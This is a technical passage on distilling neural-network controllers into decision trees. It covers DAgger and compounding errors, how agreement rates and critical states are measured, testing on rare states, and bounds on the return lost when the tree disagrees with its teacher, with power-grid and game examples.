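The usual remedy is to record the teacher's most probable action instead of a sampled one. This stops the labels from contradicting each other, but the tree then imitates a different policy from the one the teacher runs. Garrido-Merchán calculated the difference for his first key-and-door task, where the best possible return is 0.81. Networks whose training he had cut short averaged about 0.71 when they sampled their actions, but only about 0.24 when they always took the most probable one. Sampling may help because an occasional less probable action gets the agent out of a loop. Fully trained networks averaged roughly 0.77 with sampling and 0.74 without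 it.

Missing inputs have the same effect as random draws. If the teacher's inputs include the status of line C but the tree's do not, the tree can receive identical inputs for two states that the teacher treats differently. Bewley and colleagues gave one tree the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but nothing about junctions, and it never reached the accuracy of the other trees. More data doesn't solve this because the tree still lacks the measurement that distinguishes the two states.

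### Errors that compound

In closed loop, one wrong action can lead to others. Suppose the tree fails to split a busbar at 14:00. By 14:05 line A is at 104%, a state the teacher's actions had always prevented, so the record contains nothing like it and the tree may well be wrong again. The states met in operation then differ from those used for fitting, which statisticians call *covariate shift*.

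Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let each step of a run cost between 0 and 1, let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the disagreement rate in states the teacher visits. Then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \leq J(\pi) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound grows with $T^2$ because the first error can happen at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each, and in the worst case every later step incurs the maximum cost. A day on the grid has 288 steps, so a tree with 99.8% agreement would make about 0.6 errors a day if errors did not affect later steps. The bound allows an extra cost of 166 out of a possible 288. Errors add far less cost in most systems, but quadratic growth occurs in some constructed examples, so the bound cannot be tightened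 in general.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For a tree it works as follows:

1. Run the teacher in the simulator, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree control the simulator, and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the teacher would do in each of those states, without letting it take over.
4. Add these state-action pairs to the record and fit a new tree to everything collected so far.
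5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

In the example, the second round adds the state at 14:05, with line A at 104%, and the teacher's output for that state. Ross and colleagues also let the teacher make some of the decisions during early rounds, since the first trees may reach states that no later tree will. Step 3 takes a fraction of a second when the teacher is a network, but it can be slow and expensive when the teacher is human.

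The corresponding guarantee is

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \leq J(\pi) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error any single allowed tree could achieve over the states collected in $N$ rounds, and the $O(1)$ term does not grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterward. If the teacher can always undo a missed split at a cost of 3, and $\epsilon_N$ is 0.2%, the main term for a day is $3 \times 288 \times 0.002$, or about 1.7. But if a single error can black out the grid for the rest of the day, $u$ approaches 288 and the advantage over the first bound disappears.

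A small tree may also be unable to fit all the collected states, in which case $\epsilon_N$ stays high however long DAgger runs. The guarantee requires a learning method with a proven limit on its errors over successive rounds. Bastani and colleagues note that no such method exists for decision trees, so the guarantee does not strictly cover trees fitted with CART. VIPER, which builds on DAgger, uses CART anyway as a heuristic.

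DAgger often works in practice. In Garrido-Merchán's Lunar Lander experiments, rule lists fitted only to the teacher's own runs crashed at every resolution, with returns between −467 and −240, even though finer bins improved their agreement with the teacher. With DAgger, the return rose from −201 at two bins to 155 at twelve, compared with the teacher's 221. DAgger made almost no difference on the two-link arm, as expected if $u$ is small. Garrido-Merchán attributes this to the task being self-correcting.

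Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that a student trained only on the teacher's runs can avoid quadratic growth in error if it uses a logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving the teacher's action a low probability. Methods like DAgger then have no general advantage when the teacher is deterministic. The main results assume that the student's class of policies contains the teacher. A small tree can rarely represent its network exactly, so these results offer limited reassurance for distilled trees.

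The error can be worse when actions are continuous quantities such as forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the system naturally damps disturbances. That theorem does not apply to a tree with constant leaves, because such a tree is not smooth, but another theorem in the paper does. It shows that if the system may be unstable, like a pole balanced on a cart, no method that learns only from the teacher's runs can rule out exponential growth in the error.

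Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that the error stays limited if the teacher's runs cover the possible states widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies exploratory data collection, which deliberately widens the range of recorded states.

### Finding the states that matter

DAgger finds states that the tree's own errors lead to. It will probably miss an emergency with another cause, such as lightning disconnecting line B, which happens once in several years, because neither policy is likely to encounter it in a few hundred simulated days.

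The engineer can create such states on purpose and record the teacher's actions in them, for example by starting simulations with line B out of service and demand near its peak. Dmitruka and Freivalds used a form of stress-focused sampling for their grid trees. If half of a 10,000-state record comes from simulations started under stress, the tree has thousands of distinct examples to learn from instead of 20.

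Oversampling emergencies can cause false alarms. Suppose the 20 emergencies look the same to the tree as 30 ordinary states, and the engineer gives each emergency ten times the normal weight. The emergencies now outweigh the ordinary states by 200 to 30, so the tree splits the busbars in all 50. Agreement in emergencies rises from zero to 100%, while overall agreement on the original record falls from 99.8% to 99.7%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm an unnecessary split does compared with a missed one, and VIPER sets its weights by an estimate of such harm. Oversampling also helps only with the kinds of stress that someone thought to include.

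A verification program can find states in which a tree fails. Bastani and colleagues checked a tree that played a simplified version of Pong and found a starting position from which it lost. They removed the failure by making the paddle slightly longer, without changing the tree.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses such counterexamples to retrain the tree. Its program takes a block of starting states and calculates, step by step, every state the tree could take the system to. If part of a block leaves the safe region, the program traces it back several steps to states where there may still be time to recover. Half of the new training runs start from those states and half from normal ones. The program then checks the new tree and repeats the cycle.

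One VIPER tree for balancing a pole had a nearly perfect average return, yet it failed from 12 of 100 million randomly sampled starts. A test of 1,000 random runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure.

The retraining experiments used trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. On the pole task, the program could at first prove a tree safe for an average of 64 steps, and after retraining for at least 93. The same procedure without counterexamples reached at least 85, so much of the gain came from extra training and from keeping only trees that passed the check. With counterexamples, retraining took two rounds to reach what otherwise took ten. The program proved no tree safe for the full 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. The average return also fell from 496 to 423. On the simpler task of driving a car up a hill, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree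 with a complete safety proof, compared with 46 without counterexamples. The method also needs exact equations for the system, which an engineer may not have.

König and colleagues retrain the tree on reward, without a teacher, which suits a tree that will replace a network. If the tree is meant to explain the network, the engineer should instead record the network's actions in the counterexample states and refit the tree to those actions.

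All the methods that collect more labels depend on the teacher choosing good actions in the new states. A network trained on a well-run grid may have rarely encountered line A at 104%, because its own actions normally prevent it. DAgger records the network's action there as a label like any other, even if the action is a mistake.

Comparing the teacher's expectations with outcomes can help catch such mistakes. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a language model teacher supervised a robot's motion controller and helped it recover from failures. The researchers distilled the model's decisions into a tree, then revised or pruned the tree where the model's expectations differed from what happened. The final tree handled 18 or 19 of 20 new layouts correctly without the language model, about as well as hand-written rules. These were staged situations with known answers. On a real grid, checking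 the teacher's answer to a rare emergency requires either a simulator that is accurate under extreme conditions or waiting for the emergency to happen.

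## Agreement rates and the states they count

Refitting a tree on more emergencies should narrow the fidelity gap. Engineers usually check whether it has by measuring the agreement rate, but this rate depends on which states are tested and what counts as a match. The same tree can score 99.7% by one version of the rate and zero by another.

### Whose states?

The simplest test uses the states that occur while the teacher is in control. With $d_\pi(s)$ for the teacher's visitation distribution,

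$$F_{\text{teacher}} = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)]$$

The engineer can instead let the tree control the simulator and look up, at every step, what the teacher would have done. The states then follow the tree's own visitation distribution:

$$F_{\text{tree}} = \sum_s d_{\hat{\pi}}(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)]$$

Or the engineer can pick a set $C$ of critical states, in which the choice of action matters a great deal, and count each of them once:

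$$F_C = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{s \in C} \mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)]$$

Suppose line A on the small grid overloads every day at 14:00. The teacher splits the busbars at once, and the overload is gone by 14:05. The tree matches the teacher except during overloads, when it does nothing. With the teacher in control, the two disagree at one of the day's 288 steps, so $F_{\text{teacher}}$ is 99.7%. With the tree in control, the overload lasts until midnight, and the two disagree at all 120 steps from 14:00 on, so $F_{\text{tree}}$ is 58.3%. If $C$ is the set of overload states, $F_C$ is zero.

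Bewley regards $F_{\text{teacher}}$ as the default when the tree is used to explain the network, since the network stays in control and people will see the states it visits. $F_{\text{tree}}$ is better suited to cases where the tree replaces the network. Both measures give rare states very little weight, which is the reason for measuring $F_C$ as well.

Some researchers discount later steps in the visitation distribution, as they do in the return. Garrido-Merchán uses

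$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a run that starts at midnight, a disagreement at 14:00 counts 18% as much as one at the first step. This weighting is right for calculating a loss of return, but it can make a tree that fails late in the day look faithful.

Another option is to count states equally, regardless of how often a policy visits them. For the hill-climbing car, Dahlin and colleagues compared the policies at each of 10,000 points on a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities. This gives rare states as much weight as common ones, but it also gives that weight to combinations of position and velocity that the car may never reach. The method is also practical only for small state spaces. A grid with 100 values for each of 50 measurements would have $100^{50}$ points. When a grid is impractical, Dahlin and colleagues use held-out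 states instead.

### What counts as a match

Exact agreement can be too strict when a controller has many similar actions. Top-$k$ agreement counts a match whenever the tree's action is among the teacher's $k$ most probable ones. On the power grid of Dmitruka and Freivalds, which has 219 actions, the tree's top-3 agreement was almost complete, although its exact agreement was below 80%. Top-$k$ agreement uses only the ranking of actions, so it can hide a teacher's strong preference for one of them. If the teacher gives 98% probability to a busbar split and 1% each to two other actions, all three count as matches under top-3 agreement. On the small grid, which has only three actions, any tree would have 100% top-3 agreement.

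A teacher that samples its actions raises a different problem. The chance that its sampled action equals the tree's is

$$F_{\text{sampled}} = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\pi(\hat{\pi}(s) \mid s)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the teacher takes action $a$ in state $s$. This caps the score of any deterministic tree, at 0.6 in the earlier example of a teacher that splits the busbars 60% of the time. Comparing the tree with the teacher's most probable action removes the cap, but a tree can then score 100% while its readers never learn that the network does nothing four times in ten. Garrido-Merchán compares with the most probable action but calculates two rates. One weights states by the visits of the network that samples, and the other by the visits of the same network when it always takes its most probable action.

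When actions are quantities, engineers usually measure the size of the error. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* uses the mean squared error and $R^2$, the share of the variation in the teacher's output that the tree reproduces:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\hat{\pi}(x_i) - \pi(x_i)\right)^2, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{variance of } \pi(x_i)}$$

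Suppose that in one storm state out of 10,000 the network cuts a power station's output by 80 megawatts and the tree cuts it by 20, and that they match exactly everywhere else. The root mean squared error is 0.6 megawatts. A tree that is off by a harmless 0.6 megawatts in every state has the same score, so it helps to report the largest error too. Neither measure depends on the order of the actions, so good scores on recorded states did not reveal the pole-balancing tree's rapid switching. The study therefore separately measures how often the force changes sign.

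Dahlin and colleagues also compare the values of the two policies. They start both from the same $m$ states, run each to the end, and record the returns $\hat{V}_\pi$ and $\hat{V}_{\hat{\pi}}$. The error is

$$\frac{1}{\max_s |\hat{V}_{\hat{\pi}}(s)|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\hat{V}_\pi(s_i) - \hat{V}_{\hat{\pi}}(s_i)\right)^2}$$

The hill-climbing car experiment used 400 starting states and trees from two to nine levels deep. Agreement over the 10,000 grid points rose with every added level, but the value error hardly changed and even grew slightly. An engineer who looked only at agreement would have chosen the deepest tree, whereas the value error gave no reason to prefer it. Similar values are still little evidence of whether the tree explains its teacher.

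### When one action dominates

The one-leaf grid tree scored 99% only because its teacher rarely acts. A common way to expose this base-rate problem is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two policies kept their overall action frequencies but chose independently. If the teacher does nothing in 90% of states, a policy that never acts has $p_o = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so its kappa is zero. A perfect copy has a kappa of 1.

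A per-action score is easier to read. For each action, it gives the share of the teacher's uses that the tree matches. Here are both scores for three trees, tested on 10,000 states in which the teacher does nothing 9,900 times, splits the busbars 70 times and reconnects line B 30 times:

| Tree | Agreement | Kappa | Splits matched | Reconnections matched | Average over the three actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
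| Never acts | 99.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Misses every split | 99.3% | 0.46 | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Matches every split and reconnection, but adds 200 needless splits | 98.0% | 0.49 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The last tree has the lowest agreement rate but is the only one that responds to every emergency. Its kappa is about the same as that of the tree that misses every split, because kappa is calculated from counts of states, regardless of harm. The last tree's per-action average, by contrast, is misleadingly high at 99%, since only 70 of its 270 splits match the teacher's. The engineer should report that share as well.

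In an extreme case from Qian and colleagues' Atari experiments, one Ms. Pac-Man network took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and one Road Runner network did so in all 278,159. Each distilled tree had a single leaf and matched its network perfectly. Qian and colleagues say these results are uninformative. Kappa is undefined here because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) avoids such cases by discarding, before distillation, any network whose most common action made up at least 90% of its choices on random inputs. The networks belonged to simulated creatures that look for grass. A constant policy could still score almost 90%, so the score of the best constant policy should be reported next to the tree's. This comparison also matters on the power grid, where one visible leaf of Dmitruka and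 Freivalds's tree holds 89.6% of the samples.

### How many rare states a test needs

Suppose a test includes $n$ independent rare states and the tree matches the teacher in all of them. If the tree's true disagreement rate in such states were $q$, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

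Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 matches in a row, the engineer can be 95% confident that the tree disagrees in at most about 1% of such states. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) gives an exact formula for the required number at confidence $c$,

$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-q)}$$

which comes to 299 for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

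Finding the 300 states is difficult. If they occur once in 100,000 steps, a test of 10,000 states would contain 0.1 of them on average, and about 90% of such tests would contain none. At that rate, the 20,000 held-out pairs in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* would contain 0.2 on average. Collecting 300 would take about 30 million steps, or 285 years of grid operation at five minutes a step.

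Even if the tree and teacher agree in all 10,000 states, the upper bound on their overall disagreement rate is 3 in 10,000. That is thirty times the frequency of the rare states, so the tree could still disagree with the teacher in every one of them.

The rule also assumes that the states are independent, but rare states tend to cluster. If 300 overloads come from only three storms, the engineer may have little more than three separate observations, and the upper bound for three is 63%. The test states also need to be new. If a tree fails and the engineer refits it to the failures, a clean result on the same 300 states proves little. Engineers have long used a fixed number of failure-free trials to certify the reliability of mechanical and electrical parts, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the idea to classifiers.

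### Sampling rare states on purpose

In stratified sampling, the engineer divides the states into groups, or strata, and decides how many to test in each. The overall agreement rate is then

$$\hat{F} = \sum_k w_k \frac{m_k}{n_k}$$

where $w_k$ is how often states of group $k$ occur in real operation, $n_k$ is the number tested and $m_k$ is the number of matches. A test could combine 9,700 ordinary states with 300 emergencies from simulations started under stress. The engineer should report each group's rate separately, because the total hides the emergencies again.

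Importance sampling makes rare states common in the simulator and corrects for this with weights. If states have distribution $d$ in real operation and $g$ in the simulator, the estimated disagreement rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d(s_i)}{g(s_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(s_i) \neq \pi(s_i)]$$

If emergencies make up half of the simulated states, 600 states include about 300 emergencies, whereas ordinary sampling would need 30 million states to produce that many. Each emergency gets a weight of 0.00002 and each ordinary state a weight of about 2.

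The saving is even greater when the engineer wants a precise estimate. For ordinary sampling, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a study of self-driving cars, gives a sample size of

$$n \geq \frac{\text{variance}}{\mu^2\,\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of the event, $\epsilon$ the relative error allowed and $\delta$ the accepted chance of exceeding it. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, a 10% error and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 200 million samples. The formula is cautious, but the number grows in proportion to $1/\mu$ in any case.

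On a real grid, the engineer cannot draw states directly from $g$. The usual approach is to change the probabilities of chance events in a simulation, such as line failures and surges in demand, and to weight each run by the ratio of its events' real probability to their simulated probability. These ratios multiply over a long run, so a few runs can end up with nearly all the weight. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) recommends watching for large weights or, equivalently, a small effective sample size. A common formula for effective sample size is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If 999 runs have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 900, the effective sample size is about 1.2. This check cannot reveal a kind of emergency that the simulations never produced.

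### Rare states that nobody has foreseen

Both methods require someone to describe the rare states in advance. With fifty continuous measurements, hardly any state occurs twice, so the engineer samples categories of states, such as "line B out of service and demand near its peak". If nobody has thought of a category, it has no stratum, and the simulator hasn't been set up to produce it more often.

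In a small system, an engineer can check every reachable state. Garrido-Merchán listed them all for his first key-and-door task and recorded the network's most probable action in each. Checking every state reveals disagreements even in states that the network almost never visits, where they would barely lower $F_{\text{teacher}}$. His exact calculations are practical for perhaps 100,000 states, far too few for a power grid.

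Random disturbances can push the system into some states that nobody listed. The pole-balancing study added noise to the network's forces while recording. The noise pushed the pole close to falling, so the recordings showed how the network recovered. The survey of safety validation also describes coverage measures, which estimate how much of the range of possible disturbances or reachable states the tests have explored.

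Ordinary operating records can put an upper bound on how often an unforeseen kind of state occurs, though not on the harm it might do. *Very Fast Streaming Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) applies the rule of three to streams of data. After 1,000 items with nothing new, the chance that the next item is new is below 0.003, with 95% confidence. A year on the grid has 105,120 steps, so a year with nothing new would lower the bound to about 1 in 35,000 if the steps were independent.

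The bound also loosens when it must hold for many kinds of event at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this problem, which also arises in medicine when none of several possible complications occur in a trial. A simple correction for 20 kinds of event replaces 3 with $\ln(20/0.05)$, or about 6, so getting the same bound at the same confidence takes about twice as many observations.

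### Which states are critical?

Measuring $F_C$ requires a way to choose $C$. Most published methods use action values: $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects scenes from simulations to show people how an agent behaves, ranks states by the gap between the best and the worst action. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its formula as

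$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*I Don't Think So* (2021), which selects scenes where two agents disagree, uses as its baseline a version with the gap between the best and second-best actions. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use the gap between the best action and the average. These choices can rank the same states very differently:

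| Values of four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9, 9.8, −100 | 110 | 0.1 | 27.6 |
| 10, −40, −40, −40 | 50 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 10, 10, −40, −40 | 50 | 0 | 25 |

In the top row, only one action is dangerous and almost any tree will avoid it, yet the state has the largest gap between the best and worst actions. A grid with 219 actions probably has at least one disastrous action in most states, so measuring this gap would mark nearly every state as critical. In the bottom row, two actions are equally good and the other two cause serious harm. The gap between the best and second-best actions is zero, so a measure based on that gap would leave the state out.

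Selecting states with a large gap can also favor easy decisions. In a simplified Pac-Man game, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that HIGHLIGHTS's formula favored positions right next to food, where most players already know what to do. A tree would probably match its teacher in those states, which would raise $F_C$ without testing the tree much. Another risk is selecting near-duplicate states. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen and keeps the more important of the two. This leaves room for less important but different states.

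Huang and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no action values. It marks a state as critical when the entropy of the teacher's action probabilities is low, meaning that one or a few actions have most of the probability. They found action values more reliable, because a network can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains one model to predict the return from recorded runs and another to find the states that matter for the prediction. The method can also look for states that distinguish two policies, which might suit a comparison of tree and teacher, but it can learn only from states in the recordings.

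Measures based on the teacher's values or probabilities fail when the teacher's estimates miss a danger. In the earlier example, line C is almost full and splitting the busbars causes a blackout. If the network estimates that splitting and doing nothing are about equally safe, the gap is small and the state never enters $C$. Huang and colleagues call this a false negative. People may not notice the omission either. In the group's Pong experiment with 72 participants, critical states that showed a wrong action clearly reduced trust in the controller, but a set with an important state missing did not.

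A high return doesn't guarantee good estimates. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a Pong network that scored between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, and its action probabilities still appeared to underrate a range of important situations. To check, they returned the simulator to a chosen moment, replaced the network's next $n$ actions with random ones, and measured the average loss of return. They call this loss the true criticality:

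$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}[\text{return with the network's actions}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{return with } n \text{ random actions}]$$

These simulations are too slow to run during operation, so Grushin and colleagues used them to calibrate a quick measure, the gap between the network's largest and smallest action values or log probabilities. Because most moments scored low on this measure, they spread part of their sample evenly over its range and drew the rest at random to catch critical moments it had missed. From the results, they estimated how many random actions the network could tolerate at each moment. The measure is noisy, but it can still help decide which moments to examine. In Beamrider, a shooting game, the 5% of moments with the smallest estimated tolerance contained 47% of one network's losses.

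True criticality still misses the state with line C, because it identifies states where departing from the network's action does harm, and here departing helps. Suppose a blackout gives a reward of −100 and the network's action, the split, causes one. A random choice among splitting, doing nothing and reconnecting line B, which is already in service, causes a blackout only a third of the time, for an average reward of about −33. The true criticality is $-100 - (-33) = -67$, so the network's choice appears to need little protection.

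A rule based on physical measurements does not depend on the network's output. Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, just below the roughly 90% at which intervention begins. Their rule would catch the danger on line C, but not a danger that shows up in some other measurement. The engineer can also simulate each available action and compare the outcomes. With line C, the gap between splitting and doing nothing would be 100, regardless of the network's output. This method requires a separate set of simulations for every action in every tested state, and the simulator has to model line C correctly.

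## What a disagreement costs

An agreement rate does not measure how much return a student loses by disagreeing with its teacher. In a small decision problem from Bastani and colleagues, a student that copies its teacher almost everywhere gets no reward, while another that copies it almost nowhere gets nearly the full reward.

### One decisive step

The agent starts at position 0 in a row numbered from $-k$ to $k$ and can move left or right for at most $3(k+1)$ steps. With $k = 9$, there are 19 positions and 30 steps. At position −8, the agent can also move down to a goal worth 30. Reaching position 9, at the right-hand end, earns slightly less, say 29.5. There are no other rewards, and the run ends early if the agent collects either reward or leaves the row.

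The teacher moves left eight times, then down, and collects 30. The two students are too simple to copy this, because each can make only one kind of move:

| Student | Decisions in a run | Same as the teacher's | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Always right | 10 | 1 | 29.5 |

The always-left student walks straight past the goal. Its only departure from the teacher is at position −8, where it should have moved down. The always-right student departs from the teacher at every position from 0 to 8 and loses half a point. Testing both on the states the teacher visits gives the same ranking, with eight matches out of nine for always-left and none for always-right. A longer row makes the contrast starker. With $k = 999$, the always-left student agrees with the teacher in 999 of its 1,000 decisions and still earns nothing. (The proof in the appendix by Bastani and colleagues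 puts the always-right student's disagreement at 29 steps in 30. Direct counting gives 9 in 30, since the run ends early, but the ranking is the same.)

Choosing a student by agreement therefore gives the wrong replacement for the teacher. "Always left" describes the teacher better than the other student does, but it leaves out the one move that decides the outcome.

### Adding up the loss

The advantage of an action compares it with what a policy $\pi$ would have done:

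$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

As before, $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. If $\pi$ is deterministic, the action it chooses has zero advantage, and a worse action has negative advantage.

Advantages add up to the exact difference in return between two policies. To see why, let the student $\hat{\pi}$ control the first $t$ steps of a run and the teacher $\pi$ all the rest, and call the expected return $H_t$. Then $H_0$ is the teacher's return, which can be written $\eta(\pi)$, and $H_t$ approaches the student's return $\eta(\hat{\pi})$ as $t$ grows. $H_t$ and $H_{t+1}$ differ in a single decision, the one at step $t$. The student has controlled everything before it and the teacher controls everything after it, so

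$$H_t - H_{t+1} = \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t, \hat{\pi}(s_t))\right] = -\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[A^\pi(s_t, \hat{\pi}(s_t))\right]$$

Adding these differences over all steps cancels everything except the two ends, $\eta(\pi)$ and $\eta(\hat{\pi})$. The last step is to group the visits to each state, using the discounted visitation distribution $d$ from the previous section. States where the two policies agree contribute zero, which leaves only the set $D$ of states where they differ:

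$$\eta(\pi) - \eta(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d^{\hat{\pi}}(s)\left[-A^\pi(s, \hat{\pi}(s))\right]$$

To calculate how much return the student loses, take each state where the student and teacher choose different actions, multiply how often it occurs by how much return the student's action loses there, and add up the results. This is the performance-difference identity, which Garrido-Merchán credits to Kakade and Langford.

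The row of positions has no discounting, so losses add up step by step. The always-left student loses 30 at position −8. The always-right student disagrees with the teacher on nine moves. It loses nothing on the first eight, because the teacher could still take over, walk back and reach the goal in time. Only the ninth, from position 8 to 9, causes a loss, because it trades 30 for 29.5.

Swapping the two policies in the derivation gives a second form of the identity, with the teacher's visitation and the student's values:

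$$\eta(\pi) - \eta(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d^{\pi}(s)\,A^{\hat{\pi}}(s, \pi(s))$$

Both forms are exact. This one suits an engineer who has measured disagreement on the teacher's runs, and Garrido-Merchán uses it for his bounds.

### A bound that is usually too loose

Suppose the engineer knows only the disagreement rate $\epsilon$, over states weighted by the teacher's visitation. If every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, every return lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. No advantage can then be larger than the distance between those limits, $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Assuming the worst in every disagreeing state gives

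$$|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\hat{\pi})| \leq \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \times \epsilon \times \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1% disagreement, the bound is 200. Returns in such a system range from −100 to 100, so any two policies differ by at most 200 and the bound adds no information. This is true whenever $\epsilon$ is at least $1-\gamma$. To guarantee a loss of at most 2, or 1% of the range, the tree would have to agree with its teacher in 99.99% of states.

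The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 100, appears twice because the policies can disagree at roughly that many steps in a run, and each disagreement might ruin roughly that many later steps. The $T^2\epsilon$ bound of Ross and colleagues grows quadratically for the same reason. Garrido-Merchán notes that no bound based on disagreement alone can avoid this quadratic growth in general.

### Equal rates, unequal costs

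A tighter bound keeps the actual advantages:

$$|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\hat{\pi})| \leq \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d^\pi(s)\,|A^{\hat{\pi}}(s,\pi(s))| \leq \frac{A_{\max}\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, ignoring its sign, in any disagreeing state. Here are three invented trees for the power grid. Each disagrees with the teacher in 1% of states, and each has a worst-case bound of 200:

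| Where the tree disagrees | Given up each time | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses another, almost equally good split | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Does nothing in severe overloads | 40 | 40 |
| Mostly chooses another split, but in 0.01% of states does nothing in a severe overload | 0.02 or 40 | 0.42 |

In the last row, 1% of the disagreements cause about 95% of the loss. An engineer with a limited budget for repairs should start with those, but couldn't tell that from the agreement rate.

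An engineer who plans to run the tree can tighten the bound further by dropping every state where the tree's action is better than the network's, since those states cannot add to the loss. Dropping them would be a mistake if the tree is meant to explain the network, because every departure from the network is then an error. The version with absolute values suits that purpose better, although it measures how much is at stake in a decision and not how a reader would respond.

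### The key-and-door experiment

Garrido-Merchán calculated all of these quantities for his first key-and-door task, with its 16,944 reachable states. Reaching the goal earns 1, each step costs 0.01, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The figures below are averages over the middle half of the runs, with fifteen fully trained networks and fifteen whose training he had cut short:

| Programs | Disagreement | Worst-case bound | Advantage bound | Actual difference in return |
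|---|---|---|---|---|
| From fully trained networks | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| From networks with training cut short | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| The same, after edits that raised the return | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

The worst-case bounds are useless because even the smallest is about five times the largest difference the reward limits allow. For the fully trained networks, the advantage bound was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700.

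The bound was also exact there because these programs never lost anything by disagreeing with the network, so all the terms had the same sign and none cancelled. The difference of 0.073 is a gain for the program, and the one-sided version of the bound puts its possible loss at zero. This will not always hold. Programs distilled from the half-trained networks were better than the network in some states and worse in others. Taking absolute values adds the gains to the losses, so the bound in the middle row is about twice the actual difference.

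None of this is available before the engineer has both policies and a complete model of the task. The values come from a system of linear equations, one for each reachable state:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s')$$

where $r(s)$ is the reward for the policy's action in $s$ and $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that this action leads to $s'$. A second system of the same size gives the visitation. Solving such a system by standard methods takes work proportional to the cube of the number of states, so 100,000 states need about 200 times as much as 16,944. The table of transition probabilities would have ten billion entries, though most are zero in practice and software can exploit that. A power grid with fifty measurements has vastly more states than that, and nobody knows its exact transition probabilities either.

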